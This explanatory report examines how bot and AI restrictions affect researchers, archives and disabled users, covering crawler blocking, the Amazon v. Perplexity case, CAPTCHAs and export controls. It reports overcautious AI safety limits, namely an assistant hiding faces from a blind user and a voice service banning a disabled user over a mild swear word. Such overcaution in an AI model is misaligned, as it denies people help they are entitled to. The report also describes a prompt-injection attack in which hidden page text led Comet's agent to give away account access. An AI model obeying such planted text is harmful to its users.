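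A crawler could hardly have avoided these refusals by behaving better. About 80% of the refusing sites refused every request. They used 31 different status codes, the numbers that indicate how a server handled a request, and often used them wrongly. Code 429, for example, means "too many requests" and is meant for crawlers that should slow down. But 40% of the sites that sent it refused permanently, so slowing down would not have helped.

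The figure of 1.68% understates what Common Crawl loses today. It excludes sites that disallow CCBot in robots.txt, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found made up 9.5% of the million most visited sites by September 2025. The two percentages describe different sets of sites, so they can't be added. The 1.68% figure also excludes refusals sent with a success code, which studies that rely on status codes miss, according to *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026). The snapshot is also three years old and predates Cloudflare's tools for blocking AI bots, a category in which Cloudflare includes CCBot.

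Other researchers collect data with an automated browser, which behaves more like a person. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested four browser set-ups on 10,000 sites and found that 7% to 15% of the sites refused them, depending on the set-up. Bot detection accounted for 82% of the refusals. Refusals depended on which security firm protected a site, not on the site's popularity, so researchers cannot correct the sample by balancing popular and obscure sites. If one firm's customers are more likely both to track visitors and to refuse automated browsers, a study will underestimate how many sites track visitors, and its data will not reveal the error. Yet 83% of the measurement papers surveyed in *Detecting Bot Detection* did not report how many sites had refused them.

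### How blocking skews the data left over

Blocking changes the makeup of the data that crawlers can collect as well as the amount, because sites that refuse crawlers differ from sites that admit them. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades news outlets. Among the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. The researchers took their historical data from the Internet Archive, so they could not have measured this trend without one of the crawlers that publishers now refuse.

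Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern with GPTBot alone:

| News outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check | Share that disallows GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

They also examined FineWeb, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl used to train language models. Between 2020 and 2025 the share of its text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, and the share from strongly partisan sites rose. The size of that rise is unclear, because the paper gives a relative increase of 12% in one passage and increases of more than 40% in another, using different periods. The paper does not claim that the blocks caused these changes. The share of FineWeb text that a scoring model rated as educational did not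 decline. It was 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% afterwards.

Most discussion of this skew concerns chatbots, but it also affects researchers who use the same crawl data. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable news sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' study disallow CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. A political scientist who uses Common Crawl to study how the press covered an election would therefore lose many of the reputable sites and keep most of the misinformation sites.

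Whether AI blocks wrongly catch Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, depends on what a site wants to prevent. Datasets derived from Common Crawl supplied over 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. A newspaper that wants to prevent unlicensed training has good reason to block CCBot, but academics lose the data even though the block works as intended. A site that only wants to protect its server has much less reason to block it, since thousands of people can use one copy from Common Crawl instead of each sending a crawler. Because AI developers and academics get the same data from Common Crawl, a site can't block one group and allow the other by listing crawler names.

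Publishers and popular sites make up most of the samples in this research, and they are not typical of the web. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 of 569 startup websites (3.2%) disallowed at least one training crawler in their robots.txt files in October. The company behind the study has an interest in the subject because it sells measurements of how visible businesses are in AI answers, but the result is plausible, since startups want people to find them. Thirteen of these sites disallowed CCBot and 11 disallowed GPTBot. The difference is too small to mean much, but the owners were evidently not singling out AI companies.

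### Whether the blocks stop AI companies

The case for blocking depends partly on whether it reliably keeps content away from AI developers. Liu and colleagues tested this by setting up websites and recording which crawlers followed robots.txt. They obtained results for eight of the 24 names on their list. Seven crawlers obeyed, including CCBot and those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Meta. Bytespider, which belongs to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, did not. Three of the other names do not belong to real crawlers, and there was nothing to observe for the remaining 13, so the test provides little evidence about smaller or less open companies. Heise online's claim that AI companies don't comply with robots.txt is too sweeping, but an earlier controlled study, which Mehri and colleagues cite, found that compliance varies by type of crawler and falls as the instructions become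 stricter.

A firewall can block a crawler that ignores robots.txt, but only if it recognises the crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that news sites which actively blocked AI crawlers identified them only by the name the crawler sent. Liu and colleagues found that security firms' lists of AI crawlers were incomplete, and that active blocking cannot stop some companies from training on a site's pages. Google is the clearest example. Google-Extended, the name a site uses to keep its pages out of some of Google's AI models, is only an instruction in robots.txt, and no separate crawler uses it. A firewall would therefore have to block Googlebot, and the site would risk disappearing from Google's search results.

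Blocking by name works best against operators who identify themselves honestly, including the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. An AI scraper disguised as a browser passes a name check, and so does a crawler with a new name on most of Cloudflare's sites. A name list can therefore have both low precision and low recall. Nobody has measured the recall, because a site's count of AI crawlers leaves out the scrapers it fails to recognise.

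Blocks also come too late for much of the older material, because anyone who downloaded a dataset containing it still has the text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that more than 20% of the pre-2024 Common Crawl text in an educational version of FineWeb came from pages that their domains now disallow CCBot from crawling.

Blocks can still help publishers. Seven of the eight crawlers that Liu and colleagues could test comply, and some of them belong to the companies most able to pay for a licence. Refusing them gives a newspaper something to bargain with, even if other scrapers get the articles anyway. The case for blocking the Archive's crawler is weaker, because an AI company willing to break the Archive's terms may be equally willing to disguise a scraper and visit the newspaper directly.

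### Libraries, repositories and researchers

AI crawlers cause problems for libraries and academic repositories, which may also have to block them. In 2025 the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, an association of online collections of research papers, surveyed its members about aggressive bots. More than 90% of the 66 repositories that replied had encountered them, typically more than once a week, and many had experienced slowdowns or outages. The same year, 43 cultural institutions responded to a survey by the GLAM-E Lab, which works with museums and libraries on open access. Traffic had recently risen at 39 of them, and 27 of those 39 attributed the rise to bots collecting AI training data. Both surveys were voluntary, and institutions whose websites had recently crashed were probably more likely to answer.

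The overload threatens legitimate users, who cannot read papers when a repository's server is down. But repositories exist partly so that other programs can copy their records into academic search engines, and a filter that blocks every robot also blocks those programs. Small repositories usually have no staff to distinguish these programs from the robots that cause the overload.

Researchers lost access to social media platforms more abruptly. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its API in 2023, and most academics could not afford the new prices. Reddit started charging for large-scale access the same year, and its chief executive said that it should not give its data away to some of the world's largest companies. Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts that many academic studies depended on, lost its access. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how posts spread on Facebook.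 Only Reddit's change was mainly about AI, so AI restrictions explain only part of the lost access. X's owner, Elon Musk, blamed spam bots for the end of free access, though he later blamed scraping by AI companies when he limited how many posts people could read. CrowdTangle's closure had little to do with AI.

A 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research for Reuters comes closer than any crawl to measuring how such closures affect research. The 167 researchers surveyed reported 30 cancelled projects on X, 47 stalled projects and 27 projects whose researchers had moved to another platform. Some respondents also feared that X would sue them, so the API's price was not the only cause. Since then, the EU has given approved researchers a legal right to request data from the largest platforms, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for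 obstructing researchers' access to its public data.

Even that survey counted only projects that somebody had already planned, so it would have missed a doctoral student who chose another subject because the data were unavailable. Server records would also leave out that student, because a server can refuse only requests that are made. Over-compliance therefore lowers the number of refusals. If Common Crawl skipped every site that had ever refused it, the next study of its snapshots would find almost no refusals but cover much less of the web.

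Terms of service make this worse. A 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite, found that robots.txt files restricted 5% of C4, another dataset made from Common Crawl, while the sites' terms of service restricted 45%. Commercial scraping companies may never read the terms, but a university's lawyers will, and they may well tell researchers not to collect from sites whose terms forbid it, even where robots.txt allows it.

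One way to estimate the missing research would be to count published studies that use a platform's data before and after it closed, and compare them with studies of a platform that stayed open. The comparison would be rough because papers take years to appear, and researchers who moved to the open platform would make the loss look larger than it was. It would also not measure the effect on Wayback Machine users, who often want a single page and seldom mention in print that they failed to find it.

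## Case reports and court records on accessibility tools

Some disabled people use software that reads web pages for them and acts on what it finds, as bots do. A screen reader, for example, speaks a page aloud for a blind person. The browser turns the page's code into an ordered list of headings, links, buttons and image descriptions, and the screen reader steps through that list, not the image on the screen, as its user types commands. A website that uses mouse movement to recognize human visitors will detect none from this user.

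Some assistive tools run partly on a server. WebAnywhere, a screen reader that University of Washington researchers presented in 2008 for blind people using borrowed or public computers, fetched pages through its own server, so websites received requests from that server instead of the user's computer. An AI agent in a browser reads the page and clicks for the user, and it also usually depends on a company's servers to decide what to click.

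Blocks affect some of these tools more than others. An ordinary screen reader works on a page the browser has already fetched and doesn't identify itself to the site, so the robots.txt rules and name lists that keep out archives don't affect it. But a firewall can refuse a reader that fetches pages through a server, just as it refuses an unknown crawler.

AI agents could help disabled people use the many web pages that are badly built. *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People* (Zong and Elavsky, 2026) cites a study that found accessibility flaws in over 95% of a million leading web pages. An unlabelled button can stop a screen reader, but an agent may recognise the button from a screenshot and press it. Zong and Elavsky warn that what suits AI may not suit disabled people. For example, plain-text pages written for language models lack the headings that screen-reader users navigate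 by.

Researchers have documented for more than fifteen years how tests that check whether a visitor is human obstruct blind people. Most accounts of harm from restrictions aimed at AI are predictions by lawyers and advocacy groups about what a court or company might do with a broad rule. Only a few reports describe named people who were harmed. The most prominent predictions come from a lawsuit about shopping.

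### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. If a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed by a digital rights group in support of Perplexity, divides Comet into the browser, the Assistant and Perplexity's servers. Only the browser, which runs on the user's computer, communicates with Amazon.

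Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not want Perplexity's agents in its store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and Perplexity released an update that evaded it within 24 hours. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA makes it an offence to intentionally access a protected computer without authorization, and it allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits.

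#### The injunction

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on March 9, 2026. The main question was whether the consent of Comet's users was enough to let the Assistant into their accounts when Amazon had refused it access in its terms of service and in a cease-and-desist letter. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* explains that the judge thought Amazon's refusal would probably prevail. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of the store and required it to delete the customer data it had collected there.

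Judge Chesney gave Perplexity seven days to ask the federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to intervene. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the court paused the injunction just before it was due to take effect. The injunction therefore never stopped anyone, disabled or not, from using Comet on Amazon.

#### Amazon's reasons

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and bar them from customers' accounts. Perplexity's Comet browser identifies itself to websites as Google Chrome. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla employee who sides with users against websites, replies that Vivaldi and Brave often do the same, because many sites work badly in browsers they don't recognise. This explains why a new browser would use Chrome's name, but not why Comet's Assistant couldn't send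 a separate signal while acting. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) says Perplexity declined to use an identifying string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

Identifying an assistive tool to a website can be awkward for disabled people. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the web's technical standards, advises designers of web features not to reveal that a visitor is using assistive technology, because sites could learn of a disability or treat the visitor worse. A label that says only "AI agent" would reveal much less, because most people who use agents are not disabled. But a customer who needed an agent to complete a purchase could not use a labelled one under Amazon's terms.

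Amazon also has a real security concern. Language models do not reliably distinguish their user's instructions from other text they read, so an attacker can hide commands in a web page, a technique called prompt injection. Educated Guesswork describes an attack Brave demonstrated on Comet. A user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, and hidden instructions on the page led the agent to give the attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and email. On Amazon, a hijacked agent could order goods or post fake reviews. Educated Guesswork argues that this is no worse than an ordinary browser flaw, but says criminals might use prompt injection against shoppers if it became easy and cheap.

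The security argument applies to much less software than Amazon's legal theory does. An ordinary screen reader may read a hidden command aloud, but it does not obey it. A rule aimed at prompt injection could cover only software that lets a language model act inside an account, which would exclude most assistive tools.

Amazon's third complaint was that Comet denies customers its personalised shopping experience. This is partly a commercial objection, because Amazon sells prominent places in its search results and an agent can ignore them. EFF also points out that Amazon has its own shopping agent, Rufus, which shows only products sold on Amazon.

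#### The appeal

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The judges found that Perplexity itself does not communicate with Amazon's servers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), they also found that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The Assistant cannot be the one who enters either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access and the Assistant is a tool, not a person.

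The judges also reasoned that courts must read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading could have exposed users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. This reasoning matters to anyone who relies on software to use a website.

The decision depends on how Perplexity built Comet. Amazon's lawyer had argued that the user could not be acting alone, because the Assistant would stop if its connection to Perplexity were cut. Educated Guesswork answers that the agent could keep working without a connection if Perplexity put a smaller model on the user's computer. But the blog also warns against giving much weight to where the requests come from, because a company could send its own commands through a customer's browser. On either view, the court's test depends on the software's design and is of little use for judging how dangerous the software is.

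Two earlier Ninth Circuit rulings had reached different results. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the court held a company liable after it kept using members' Facebook accounts, with their consent, despite a cease-and-desist letter. In hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022), it held that collecting information from public web pages is not access "without authorization". The new decision distinguished Power Ventures without overruling it. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but notes that the court expressly declined to set general legal rules for AI agents.

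Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against unpredictable agents, and the court refused on September 10. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity later that month, relying more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. People who send Muse to the store now see a notice that an unauthorized agent violates Amazon's conditions. Customers who use Muse because the store's own pages are hard to operate would see it too.

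### What a broader reading could have reached

ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle*, written before the appeal hearing by a civil liberties group that opposed Amazon's reading, argues that nothing in Amazon's theory was specific to AI. It covered any software that handles information from a logged-in account in an automated way against the site's wishes. The ACLU lists tools whose users and developers could have faced claims:

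- screen readers for people with low vision or dyslexia
- browser extensions that switch a page to dark colours or change the spacing of its text, for people with visual or cognitive disabilities
- popup blockers, which can protect people with photosensitive epilepsy and reduce distraction for people with autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)

The list is a prediction about what companies could have done, not a record of threats by Amazon or anyone else against a screen reader's developer. A large retailer would probably be reluctant to sue over a screen reader, if only because disability law and public opinion would be against it. A small developer might still worry about being sued.

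EFF makes the same prediction and adds a documented case. In 2020 Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to the developers of Friendly Social Browser, which lets people customise how Facebook looks, and threatened them with anti-hacking laws. Friendly is not mainly an accessibility tool, but several tools on the ACLU's list also change a page's appearance.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning protects some of these tools better than others. An extension that changes colours on the user's computer is further from "accessing" a site than Comet is. A tool like WebAnywhere, whose server fetches the page, comes closer to doing so, because the judges relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon. The hiQ decision would help such a tool on public pages, but probably not inside the accounts that blind people need to use to bank, shop and book medical appointments.

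Contract law remains a threat. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray note that hiQ won its appeal on the hacking law but then lost on breach of contract and agreed to a judgment that included $500,000 in damages. Eric Goldman, a law professor who published McCarthy's post with his own comments, worries that if websites rely more on such terms, ordinary people could unknowingly break them. He also thinks it is reasonable for the law to respect a clear refusal like Amazon's, and he sees no easy way to satisfy both concerns.

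### Tests for human visitors

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from programs, such as typing distorted letters or picking out the photographs that contain a bus. A screen reader cannot describe the picture without giving away the answer, so many sites offer blind visitors a recording of garbled speech instead. Bigham and Cavender tested such recordings with more than 150 blind and sighted people in 2009. The blind participants solved 43% on the first attempt. Their success rate rose to 68% with redesigned controls that let them replay the sound without the screen reader talking over it.

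Later designs worked better. In 2012 Lazar and colleagues tested SoundsRight, in which users press a key whenever they hear a particular sound, such as a bell, in a series of ten. The 20 blind participants succeeded more than 90% of the time. In 2020 Fanelle and colleagues had 67 visually impaired people try four new designs and a conventional audio test, though only about half completed all three sessions. All four new designs were faster and more accurate than the conventional test. Much of the harm therefore comes from the choice of test rather than the need for one.

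In its 2023–24 survey, WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, asked screen-reader users which web features caused them the most trouble, and CAPTCHAs still came first. More than 1,500 people answered. Because they were volunteers, the survey cannot show what share of all blind users a CAPTCHA has shut out, but it confirms that the laboratory results match a common experience.

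The W3C's accessibility guidelines have long required sites that use a CAPTCHA to offer versions for different senses, such as a visual one and an audio one. A deafblind person may be unable to use either. The 2023 edition, WCAG 2.2, adds that logging in should not depend on a puzzle or a memory test unless the site provides another way to log in or some help with the test. At the level most organisations aim for, the guidelines make an exception for recognising objects, so a site may still require people to pick out pictures of buses. The strictest level removes this exception. A separate W3C note on CAPTCHAs suggests alternatives that require no action from the visitor, such as form fields that only a bot would fill in.

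CAPTCHAs also miss many bots. Searles and colleagues reported in 2023 that people solved distorted-text tests with 50% to 84% accuracy, while published programs reached almost 100% in under a second. As AI improves, harder puzzles are likely to turn away more disabled people without turning away many more bots. Checks that score behaviour avoid the puzzle, but those that treat mouse movement as a sign that a visitor is human may give a low score to someone who uses only a keyboard.

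### Safety limits inside AI products

AI companies also restrict what their own products do. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing an image-describing assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Jonathan Mosen, a blind man in New Zealand, told *The New York Times* that July that he had used it for tasks such as telling apart the soap dispensers in a hotel bathroom. The app then stopped describing people's faces and told him it had obscured them for privacy reasons. He thought he should have the same information as a sighted person.

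OpenAI had reasons for caution. A model that recognises faces could identify strangers, some places restrict the use of biometric data without consent, and descriptions of faces can be biased or wrong. But the limit Mosen met covered descriptions as well as identification, even though saying that a man has grey hair and is smiling does not reveal his name. OpenAI acknowledged the loss in its report on the model that September, noting that testers wanted to know about their own faces and those of people they met.

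In 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that ElevenLabs had banned Joyce Esser, a British woman with motor neurone disease who had lost the ability to speak and used the company's artificial copy of her voice. The ban followed a joking message she typed telling her husband to get his "arse in gear". ElevenLabs later restored her account. A rule against abusive language makes some sense for a voice-cloning service, because people use cloned voices to harass and deceive. But Esser used the clone for ordinary conversation at home, and the ban left her without it because of a mild swear word.

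### Emotion recognition at work and school

Since February 2025, the EU has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, school or university, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers doubted that these systems are reliable across cultures and people, and worried about the power employers and teachers have over those they monitor.

The same technology can help someone who has difficulty reading faces. In a Stanford trial published in 2019, 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12 continued their usual therapy, and at home some also used smart glasses that recognised facial expressions and named the emotion. The children with glasses improved more on a standard measure of social skills. The ban does not apply at home, but a school that wanted to provide the glasses would need the exception.

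The European Commission's guidelines on the ban interpret its exception for "medical reasons" narrowly. Therapeutic use means the use of certified medical devices, and the exception does not let employers monitor staff for stress or burnout. Yet the guidelines also list helping autistic employees or students, and improving access for blind or deaf people, as examples of what the exception allows. An app that tells a blind worker how a colleague seems to feel is assistive, but if its developer has not had it certified as a medical device, it is unclear which passage would prevail.

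Some uses fall outside the definition of emotion recognition, so they don't need the exception. Under the guidelines, concluding that a person is happy counts as recognising an emotion, but noticing that the person is smiling does not. A description app could therefore report a smile and let the user interpret it, which would suit many blind people but not an autistic person who has difficulty working out what the smile means. A cautious developer might keep a useful feature out of schools and workplaces, but this is a prediction about over-compliance and not a reported case.

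### What case reports say about frequency

Mosen's and Esser's cases both show that a safety limit can cut off a disabled user, but they support different conclusions about how many people were affected. If the app hid faces from Mosen because of a general setting, as its message suggests, it presumably hid them from every tester. Be My Eyes had nearly 200 testers that summer and 16,000 by September, so one report of such a setting can describe every tester's experience. Esser's ban probably depended on how ElevenLabs judged particular messages, so her case doesn't establish how common such bans are. One ban among 20 people who speak through a cloned voice would be a rate of 5%, and one among 20,000 would be 0.005%.

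Journalists tend to hear about striking cases and from people confident enough to complain. Someone who abandons a purchase after failing three audio tests rarely tells anyone, so published cases understate the number of people affected. They may also understate how long the harm usually lasts, because a company has more reason to fix a problem that a reporter has asked about.

Court records have a different bias, toward disputes that the parties can afford to litigate. Amazon v. Perplexity is a dispute between two companies, and no disabled customer was a party. The judges learned about screen readers from organisations that had already taken a side. A ruling can settle what a law permits, but the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often people lose access, since most never sue.

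ElevenLabs could calculate how often cases like Esser's occur if it knew which customers use a voice clone as their everyday voice. It would need to count how many of them it had suspended and how many of those suspensions it had reversed. This would be harder for Amazon, because its log records that it refused an agent but not that the customer using it was blind.

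## The record of export controls on encryption, hacking software and AI chips

Export controls are better documented than private disputes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes most American export controls, often publishes a draft, invites comments and explains what it changed. The record covers encryption in the 1990s, hacking software from 2013 and AI chips from 2022. In each case, officials had to describe a dangerous product that many harmless people also used.

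### How a dual-use control works

A US exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical features and gives each a classification number. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on that number, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Licence exceptions let some shipments go without an application. Under catch-all controls, an unlisted item can still need a licence if it is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme.

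The lists also cover software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Software is covered if it was "specially designed" for a controlled item, and technology is covered if it is "required" for the performance that makes the item controlled. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, basic learning algorithms rarely meet either test because they have so many uses, but a data set labelled to train a missile's guidance system probably would. SIPRI thinks controls could not cover every widely useful model and data set without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

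Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A chip company in California that shows controlled design files to a Chinese engineer on its own staff needs the same licence as if it had sent them to China. Officials call this a deemed export. The bureau's *Deemed Exports* lists universities and medical, biochemical and computer companies as typical licence applicants, and says the rule exempts permanent US residents. The rule uses citizenship as a proxy for the risk that knowledge will reach a foreign government. Citizenship is easy to check, but most foreign engineers pass nothing on, and US citizens can sell secrets too.

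The rules do not cover technology and software that anybody can obtain without restriction. The list in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* includes material in public libraries, at open conferences and on public websites, as well as manuscripts that authors send to journals. The rules still cover some published encryption software, and published computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The rules exempt the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation on fundamental research does not exempt controlled technology that a laboratory receives to do the work.

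The exclusion for published information protects science, and no government could recall a published paper anyway. It also means the law may control information while only a few people have it and stop controlling it once everyone does.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Until 1996 American law classed strong encryption as a munition, because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. But banks, shops and software companies needed strong encryption, and the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) describes the resulting conflict between intelligence gathering and the security of legitimate businesses.

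The main proxy was key length. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. Companies could generally export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, so Netscape offered a 128-bit web browser to Americans and a 40-bit one to foreigners. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. A foreign army could write its own strong encryption, so the limit mostly weakened the protection of ordinary customers. Defenders of the limit could reply that most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so a lot of foreign traffic would have stayed readable. Whatever the agencies learned from that traffic is secret.

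Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had invented. It said he needed one for his paper, his source code and his written instructions. After he sued, the department said it had not meant to restrict the paper. Others gave statements to the court. One said he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules, and Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, had faced a criminal investigation.

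President Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's control list in November 1996. *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy* (Clinton, 1996) cited the growing use of encryption to protect privacy and the importance of the market to the US economy. But it counted posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions. The new rules exempted source code printed on paper but covered the same code on a floppy disk.

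In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges held that these rules violated freedom of speech. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the judges considered hardly a limit. Applications referred to the President had no deadline, and no court could review the result. The judges also worried that people who need an official's permission to speak might censor themselves.

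This ruling did not end the controls by itself. The White House announced a much looser policy on 16 September 1999, and two weeks later the court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Pressure for change had been building outside the courts for years. In 1996 the National Research Council recommended relaxing the controls progressively without eliminating them, in a text that Gilmore circulated to privacy activists (*NRC Cryptography Report*, 1996). American companies also feared that European competitors would soon be able to sell more freely.

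The Bureau of Export Administration's (now BIS) *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption with keys of any length to private buyers in almost every country, usually after a technical review. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, except for ordinary retail products. Developers of open-source encryption only had to tell the agency where they had posted the code. The rule therefore made the buyer, rather than the product, the main proxy for risk, which fitted the intelligence agencies' concern better.

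Some of the damage long outlasted the export limits. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-strength encryption, which attackers could exploit against Americans as well as people abroad.

### The definition of "intrusion software"

In 2011 protesters who entered Egypt's state security offices found an offer to sell the government FinFisher, a European spyware product. Governments were using such spyware against dissidents, and no export control clearly covered it. According to EFF and its co-signers (2015), France and Britain proposed controls in 2013 because of human rights concerns.

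The proposal to control intrusion software went to the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 41 states, which agrees by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods that each member writes into its own law. The 2013 definition of "intrusion software" covered software specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and either to extract or alter data or to change how a program runs. The controls applied to products for generating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself.

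Companies hire security specialists to try to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. The specialists' software has to do much of what a criminal's software does. The important difference is that the network's owner has agreed to the test, but the definition did not mention permission.

#### The 2015 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed to apply the definition in the United States and stated that the controls would cover penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions, and BIS could ask to see their source code. BIS would normally refuse licences for products that supported "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws that the software's maker has had no time to fix. BIS said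 it did not know what impact the rule would have. Although the law did not require it to, it asked for public comment, including on whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

Many of the almost 300 comments objected that the wording covered more than the drafters intended, that it would burden legitimate business with licences, and that its control on technology could cripple research. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the language overbroad and vague and said the official FAQ had fixed neither problem. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* supported controls on spyware but found the protection for research weak.

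The proposal's exclusion for published work made the problem worse because it would have favoured public disclosure over private reporting, the more responsible choice. A researcher who finds a flaw in a German company's product usually tells the company privately, so that it can repair the flaw before criminals learn of it. Under the proposal, a sufficiently detailed private report could have needed a licence, while posting the same detail on a public website would not have.

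Some evidence came from countries that had already adopted the 2013 wording. In a documented case of over-compliance, HP withdrew in 2015 from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate flaws in phones and disclose them so they can be fixed, because it found Japan's version of the rules too difficult to comply with. In Italy, the definition covered the spyware company Hacking Team, clearly the kind of company the drafters had in mind, but officials gave it a general export licence that the government revoked only in 2016.

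#### The repair

BIS dropped the proposal, and American negotiators went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017. The Federal Register (2021) describes three changes the group published in December 2017. The entries now referred to "command and control", which narrowed them to tools an attacker uses to direct an intrusion. A new note excluded technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. Another note excluded products that only deliver basic software updates.

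The American rule of October 2021 added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. It allows exports to most destinations, with limits on government buyers in listed countries and on some private buyers in a smaller group of them. An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without its owner's authorisation. This adds the missing condition, permission, to the rule. The test works less well in practice than in principle, because the exporter has to judge what a customer will do later.

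BIS then received only 12 comments, according to the Federal Register (2022). One company argued that researchers would have to check whether a foreign colleague worked for a government before writing to them, which would discourage collaboration. BIS agreed that some checks would be necessary but kept the requirement, because otherwise governments could obtain the tools through individuals acting for them. Others called the definition of vulnerability disclosure too narrow. BIS replied that much of the sharing they described already needed no licence, and promised guidance instead of changing the wording.

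BIS also closed a loophole left by the old encryption rules. Encryption products by then had their own generous exception, so an exporter could have added encryption to a hacking tool and sold it under that exception. The final rule applied the same ban on unauthorised use to encryption products and hacking tools.

The corrected rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar members had agreed on the definition. During that time the United States had no specific control on intrusion software, though its encryption rules covered some of these products. A list of controlled American exports also does not cover spyware that companies make and sell elsewhere. In November 2021 the Commerce Department instead added the Israeli company NSO Group to a list of companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. Listing a company avoids the need to define intrusion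 software, but officials have to discover the company's conduct before they can act, and its owners can start another company.

### Chips on both sides of the line

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that were fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips, which is necessary when thousands of them train one model. It measured speed with a score that roughly multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each value it handles. The limits were a score of 4,800 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

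Nvidia designed the H800 so it could sell the chip in China without a licence. The H800 computed as fast as the H100, Nvidia's best chip, but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base of its R1 model.

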